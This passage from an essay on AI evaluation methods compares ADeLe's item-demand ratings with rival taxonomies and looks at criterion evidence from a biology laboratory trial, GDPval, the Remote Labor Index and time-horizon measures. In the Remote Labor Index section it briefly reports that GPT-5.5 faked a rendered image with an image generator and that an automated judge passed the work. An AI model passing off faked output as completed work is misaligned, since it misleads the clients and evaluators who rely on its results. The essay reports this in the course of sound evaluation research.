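For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest that uses only an item's 19 numbers to predict the chance that the model will answer the item correctly. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests, such as whether the logical reasoning demand is above 3.

They tested the forests in three settings. For familiar tasks, they held out a random tenth of the items at a time and trained on the rest, so a forest predicting success on a biology question had already trained on hundreds of others from the same test. For new tasks, they held out whole tasks from the battery of 63. For new benchmarks, they held out every task from a benchmark. Predicting success on new tasks is easier than it sounds, because tasks from one benchmark can be very alike. For example, a forest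 predicting success on MMLU-Pro's chemistry questions may have trained on its physics and biology questions, which have the same format and source.

The average AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) was 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. The averages give more weight to more accurate models. The predicted probabilities were close to the actual success rates, with average gaps of 1, 2 and 4 percentage points respectively.

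A language model trained to predict success directly from each question's text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it reached only 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it fell further behind the predictor that uses the ratings. The ratings therefore carry over to unfamiliar questions better than what the language model learned from the text.

Most of ADeLe's success on familiar tasks could come from telling benchmarks apart, which almost any detailed description of the items would allow. GPT-4o got 99% of the items right on a benchmark of date arithmetic and 27% on one about chemistry, so a forest can predict quite well just by identifying which benchmark an item comes from. A predictor that used only each benchmark's average accuracy would have an AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.88 for the full set of ratings. The 0.81 is calculated from the published accuracies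 and the item counts on the project's page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The new-benchmark setting is the best of the three for judging a taxonomy, because there the forest can't use the average accuracy of a benchmark it was trained on.

GPT-4o, which also rated the items, was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks. It was still the most predictable, at 0.876, when DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, so its rank doesn't appear to come from rating them itself.

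All 15 models are now old. The strongest, o1, dates from December 2024 and got 84% of the items right. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues report that AUROC fell on new benchmarks mainly for the reasoning models, by 0.05 to 0.11, and they attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard items. Current models are much better at reasoning than o1, so the shortage would be worse for them. If a model gets nearly everything right, its few failures may be mostly due to faulty answer keys and bad luck, which no taxonomy could predict. The scales may well work for current models, but testing that would require a harder battery.

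### Rival taxonomies on the same items

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeat the predictions with other descriptions of the same items. One uses Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels of educational goals, from knowledge and comprehension up to synthesis and evaluation. Another uses Miller and Tang's six categories of what people use language models for, such as summarising, technical help and reviewing work. The simplest is a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o gave each question.

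| What the forest knows about each item | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe numbers | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| 11 broad ADeLe dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six most useful ADeLe dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, unguessability and volume only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom's taxonomy | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
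| Bloom's taxonomy and the difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang's categories | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Miller and Tang's categories and the difficulty rating | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |

(The captions in the supplement appear to swap the last two settings for the rival taxonomies. The ADeLe figures quoted in those captions show which is which.)

On new benchmarks, Bloom's taxonomy and Miller and Tang's categories predict o1's successes about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.494. Atypicality, unguessability and volume predict better than both taxonomies in every setting, even though none of them is an ability.

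This comparison is a bit unfair to the other two taxonomies, which weren't built to predict success. A summary can be easy or hard, so knowing that a task is a summary doesn't help much in predicting whether a model will succeed. Every ADeLe scale has graded levels of difficulty. ADeLe also provides many more numbers to predict from, including the chance of guessing correctly.

A simpler predictor gives a closer contest. Instead of training a forest, Zhou and colleagues put a model's abilities and an item's demands into a formula:

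P = [(p₁^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Each p is the logistic function of the model's margin (ability minus demand) on one scale, and g is the chance of guessing correctly. This is the generalised mean that Fourati used for AGI scores, in which low values pull the result down more when r is lower. In the earlier word problem, Model A had margins of 3 in reading and −1 in arithmetic, so its values of p are 95% and 27%. Without guessing, the formula gives 61% with r = 1 (the ordinary average), 53% with r = 0.25 and 51% as r approaches 0 (the geometric mean). All three are much higher than the 27% from the rule that uses only the weakest ability.

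The best results came with r = 0.25, where ADeLe reached 0.757, Bloom's taxonomy 0.700 and Miller and Tang's categories 0.671. ADeLe still leads Bloom's taxonomy, but by 0.057, compared with 0.179 with the forest on familiar tasks. Oddly, the formula does better with Bloom's taxonomy than the trained forest does. One possible reason is that the formula accounts for guessing with every taxonomy, while the forest may have had that information only for ADeLe. The abilities in the formula come from the models' answers to the same battery, so these figures measure how well the formula fits known results more than how well it predicts new ones.

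#### What a taxonomy adds to a difficulty rating

The single difficulty rating is a more useful baseline than either taxonomy. On new benchmarks it reaches an AUROC of 0.699, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the score for ADeLe's full set of 19 numbers. An evaluator who proposes many domains should be able to show that they predict something a difficulty rating misses. Adding Bloom's taxonomy to the rating raises the AUROC by 0.007, and adding Miller and Tang's categories raises it by 0.012. Replacing the rating with all 19 numbers raises it by 0.048.

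Even that gain may not all come from separate abilities. If GPT-4o partly rates overall difficulty each time it applies a scale, the 18 ratings are 18 noisy measurements of the same thing, and combining them would predict better than one measurement. A good control would be to ask GPT-4o for a general difficulty rating in 18 different wordings and give all of those ratings to the forest, together with the chance of guessing correctly. If ADeLe still did better, the difference would come from its separate scales. Wording does affect the results, since replacing the study's one-line question about difficulty with a detailed rubric lowered AUROC on new benchmarks from 0.699 to 0.660.

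### Why prediction doesn't settle the number of domains

The 11 broad dimensions predict success on new benchmarks almost exactly as well as the full 19, at 0.745 against 0.747. Zhou and colleagues produced the 11 by merging comprehension with expression, logical with quantitative reasoning, three kinds of metacognition into one, and all five kinds of knowledge into one, using the highest rating in each group. A model could know a lot about physics and little about history, which would matter to a history teacher choosing a model, but an evaluator who judged taxonomies only by this test would have almost no reason to separate the two kinds of knowledge.

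Cutting the list to six dimensions lowers the score by only another 0.003. The six are knowing what one knows, unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. For o1 on new benchmarks, six dimensions predict better than 11 (0.737 against 0.725), probably because a forest with more inputs has more chances to learn patterns that hold only in its training benchmarks. But the six aren't a better taxonomy, because the researchers picked them for how much they mattered in predictions for these models on these items. When they repeated the ranking for each family of models, logical reasoning was second for Llama and missing from the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

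Coarse versions of a taxonomy can predict well because demands tend to be correlated across items. Suppose the reading demand equals the arithmetic demand in every item of a battery. A random forest trained on one of the two ratings will then predict as well as one trained on both, however different the two abilities are. The correlations in ADeLe's battery are weaker, but the demand for abstraction correlates at more than 0.8 with the demands for logical reasoning and a form of metacognition. The Cambridge study had to merge 16 capabilities into eight because their demands were also correlated.

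Prediction also can't show where one domain ends and the next begins. Suppose that the log-odds of a model's success on an item (the number that goes into the logistic function) are

4 − 0.8q − 0.4l

where q is the item's quantitative demand and l is its logical demand. Another evaluator doesn't believe in those two domains and rates items on "total reasoning", s = q + l, and "numerical slant", t = q − l. The log-odds are then

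4 − 0.6s − 0.2t

An item with q = 3 and l = 1 has s = 4 and t = 2, and both formulas give 1.2, which corresponds to a 77% chance of success. The two evaluators use different domains but make the same prediction for every item, so no amount of data of this kind could decide between them. Factor analysis has the same problem, because different sets of loadings can fit the data equally well. A random forest's predictions depend somewhat on how the evaluator divides up the demands, but with enough data the differences should be small.

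A rating that helps to predict success captures something about the items, which may or may not correspond to an ability in the model. Each forest learns which items a single model is likely to fail. Atypicality and volume, for example, improve the predictions, even though volume is not an ability.

A better test of whether two domains are separate would be to predict which of two models will do better on an item. Suppose one model has a reading ability of 4 and an arithmetic ability of 2, and another has the reverse. Both attempt an item that demands reading at level 4 and arithmetic at level 1, and a second item with the demands swapped. A rater who uses a single difficulty scale would probably put both items at the same level, and so would have no reason to expect a different model to do better on each. With two domains, and if success depends on the ability that is weakest relative to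 the item's demands, each model should have a 50% chance on the item that suits it and a 12% chance on the other. Zhou and colleagues suggest using ADeLe in roughly this way, to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, but they don't run the test. It would need many items that demand a lot of one ability and little of the rest, and existing benchmarks have few of these.

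## Whether domain scores predict results in real use

ADeLe's ratings help to predict which test questions a model will answer correctly, but most people use models for other tasks. A domain score therefore also needs criterion evidence, such as evidence that models with higher arithmetic scores make fewer mistakes on a company's invoices. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that they still need such evidence for their ten faculties. Prunty and colleagues asked employees which capabilities their work requires, but the answers don't show how well an AI system would do that work.

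### What a good study would need

An evaluator should choose the criterion before seeing any results. Suppose someone compares planning scores with ten outcomes that have nothing to do with planning or with each other. At the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one correlation will look significant.

The systems in the study also have to differ in their scores. If everyone uses the same model, the results can show whether that model helps, but not whether a model with a higher score would help more.

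The domain score also has to improve on predictions made from a single overall score. Suppose that planning scores correlate at 0.7 with the share of a warehouse's orders that go out on time, and that overall scores correlate at 0.7 with on-time orders and at 0.8 with planning scores. Most of the information in the two scores is then the same. The overall score alone explains 49% of the variation in on-time orders, and adding the planning score raises this to 54%. After controlling for the overall score, the correlation between planning scores and on-time orders falls to 0.33. An evaluator would need about 70 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, which is too many to test in a working warehouse.

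*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) comes fairly close to this design for tests of common sense. It examines whether models that do well on these tests also do well on downstream tasks that need the same skill, after controlling for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of test, and whether the predictions hold for a model family left out of the analysis. Two tests, False Beliefs and TRIP, had the strongest and most consistent links to the downstream tasks. Revised versions of older tests ranked models much as the originals did and predicted little better, so repairing faulty items may not improve criterion validity much. The downstream tasks are still tests, however, so doing well on them doesn't establish that a model will do well in real use.

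In real use, results also depend on the people using the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways a study of real use can go wrong. People in the control group may use AI anyway, colleagues may pass on what they learned from it, and some participants will be much better at using it than others. Developers may also update the model during the study. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version and stating which people, tasks and systems a result covers. This is good advice, but a study that fixes the version and runs for months will often describe a model that most users no longer use.

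### Biology scores and a laboratory trial

By mid-2025, the best language models outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worried that such models could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models helped novices do practical work in a laboratory.

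They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. The second group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

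Three of the five tasks were core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The researchers registered completion of all three in advance as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
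| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial found no significant difference in the main outcome, but the interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which make the cell-growing results look a little stronger than the more common two-sided tests would.

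Some results suggest a modest benefit. More people in the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and that group grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The pooled estimate of 1.42 also suggests a benefit, though the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large benefit for novices that someone might have expected from mid-2025 models' biology scores. It can't show whether models with higher biology scores help more, because participants could switch models at any time.

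Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the test results differed from the laboratory results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. A third reason appears in the transcripts, where the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong in the assembly task. These errors look like an ordinary lack of ability, which a separate score for working with sequences might have revealed.

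These results are weak evidence about later models. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only late in the study. Newer models may make fewer errors with sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Paid work is an easier criterion to study because an evaluator can give many systems the same job. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, which they built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's output with a professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already sold to clients, such as floor plans and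 animated advertisements. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, compared the two in February 2026:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240 real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| A success | Experts judge the output as good as a professional's, or better | The same, from the point of view of a reasonable client |
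| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

A model could match professionals on most tasks in one benchmark of valuable work and on almost none in another. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, although at different reasoning settings. An evaluator checking a "planning" score against "real work" could reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark they used, which is a good reason to choose the benchmark in advance.

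Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham point out that the model gets complete instructions and all the files it needs, and never has to ask a client what they meant. They expect models to become more useful in real work as scores on both benchmarks rise, but think people would still have to plan, delegate and check the work even if scores were very high.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Anthropic's Fable 5 a score of 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable that aren't yet on the leaderboard.

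The most current GDPval figures come from an independent adaptation that compares models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. These three are effectively tied, since each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points. A rating of 1866 means Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 would match a professional.

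#### Who grades the work

A criterion can be unreliable too. Scale Labs reports on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page that human reviewers agree 94.4% of the time on whether a project passes. As in L2-Bench, though, most of this agreement could be chance. The best score when the leaderboard opened was 2.5%, and two reviewers who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time.

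Replacing the human reviewers with an AI system seems to give worse results. The Remote Labor Index team built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human pass rate on four earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude. Spotting this requires opening the 3D file in the right software, which current AI systems are bad at. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for studying which domain scores predict success, but not for telling a buyer how often a model succeeds.

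### What predicts scores on work benchmarks

Zhu's July 2026 analysis is the closest thing to a test of whether several scores predict work results better than one. Four of its 12 benchmarks are economic, including GDPval and a test of customer support in banking. These four didn't form their own factor, because they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with each other.

Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either one general factor or three factors. Using three factors instead of one lowered the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Since the scores have a variance of 1, the extra factors explained about another 4% of the variation.

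That gain is small and may not be specific to work. The extra factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, and the advantage reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods. The 11 predictors always included the other three economic benchmarks, so one test of work may partly have predicted another. The three factors aren't domains from any taxonomy, and the statistical criteria all favoured a single factor.

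Tests designed around particular jobs might predict results in real use better. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, wrote tests for the occupations in GDPval and report that these predict models' GDPval scores in each occupation better than general benchmarks do. They compared only ten models, so a few unusual ones could change the result. They also tested 143 work activities, and the models ranked in much the same order on each. A model had a clear lead on 37 of the activities, and on 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b. A buyer choosing between the ten models would have learned little from separate scores for each activity.

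A single overall score can still mislead. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index that combines many tests. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA, which means Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have stopped too soon.

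A separate "office work" domain wouldn't have solved the problem. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, Astra gained about 90 points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons with Sol. Averaging the two tests would have hidden that the newer model was better at one kind of office work and worse at another.

### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, reports AI ability in units that anyone can understand. It gives AI systems software tasks and records how long each task takes a professional. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. In the version of the method that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline, the log-odds of success are

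α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time, α is higher for more capable systems, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t that makes this zero, or 2^(α/β).

Nguyen and Fithian published their analysis in October 2026. Their checklist for the validity of such a measure also works for domain scores:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks that people care about?
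2. Is one number for a task's difficulty and one for a system's ability enough, or would more numbers fit much better?
3. Does the outside scale, in this case human time, mean the same thing for every task, and did the researchers measure it well?
4. Does the scale predict which tasks AI systems find hard?
5. Do equal steps on the scale mean equal steps in difficulty?

They assume favourable answers to the first three questions and test the other two on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI systems well overall, but hardly at all for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

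This matters more for the units than for the trend. METR's horizons correlate almost perfectly with Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates before they are converted into human time (R² = 0.996). The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where the number of minutes is misleading.

#### Outside software

In other kinds of work, the time a task takes a person is a much weaker predictor of whether models succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), in which experienced workers rated 41 language models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of workplace task. An answer succeeded if the rater thought a manager would accept it without changes. The success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. On the paper's fitted curve, models succeed on about 69% of tasks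 that take a person 6 minutes and 57% of tasks that take 10 hours. About half of the job families showed no reliable relationship between human time and success.

With a curve this flat, a time horizon is almost meaningless. If a model's success rate at a given task length rose from 50% to 60%, its horizon would become about 30 times as long. Mertens and colleagues' own estimates show this effect, with success rates rising by 8 to 10 points a year while the length of task that models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months.

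The method may explain part of the flatness. The raters estimated the human times, and random errors in those estimates would weaken any relationship. The researchers also kept only tasks on which GPT-4 predicted that language models would save people at least 10% of their time, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. But the Center for AI Safety also found that success rates on freelance projects didn't fall as human time rose. For example, transcribing music can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while a model can finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours.

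Nguyen and Fithian caution that human time can be a bad predictor even if a single scale of difficulty for AI systems would work perfectly well, so this does not necessarily mean that work needs several ability scores.

### Defining domains by their outcomes

Because so little evidence links ability scores to outcomes, an evaluator could reasonably define domains by outcomes instead. AI developers already do this for dangerous capabilities. A "cybersecurity" domain in a developer's risk framework covers anything that would help someone attack computer systems, including programming skill, knowledge of old bugs and persistence. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks that require a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

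This makes sense when the decision depends on the outcome. A company deciding how strong its safeguards should be needs to know whether the model can produce working attacks, but it doesn't need to know whether planning is a distinct ability. Testing the abilities one at a time could also miss a danger that appears only when a model combines them.

An outcome-defined domain still needs criterion evidence. Turning a known flaw into an attack on a test machine is closer to the feared harm than answering security questions, but it isn't the same as breaking into a company that is defending itself. The biology trial shows how much can go wrong between a good test score and the finished work.

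The main drawback is that these domains mix abilities, so they don't explain failures well. Scale Labs sorts failed freelance projects by what was wrong with the result: 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had technical or file problems and 14.8% were inconsistent, with some projects counted more than once. If a model delivers a video that stops halfway, it may have planned badly, lost track of the brief, failed to operate the editing software or run out of budget. Each problem needs a different fix, and the label "incomplete" doesn't help the developer choose one.

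Scores in such a domain are also harder to carry over to a new job. A model that succeeds on 15% of freelance projects might succeed on a much higher or lower share of insurance claims, depending on which abilities the claims require. Results can also change without any change in the model's abilities. Wan and colleagues estimate that, apart from built-in limits such as having no body, privacy rules and companies' closed software are now the main obstacles to saving more time with language models. If a hospital gave a model access to its records, results there could improve immediately.

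An evaluator can use outcome domains for decisions and ability tests for diagnosis. In the video example, the evaluator could give the model a finished plan and see whether it completes the video, then do the same with simpler editing software. If the plan helps and the software doesn't, the developer has a reason to work on planning, and some evidence from real work supports the planning score.
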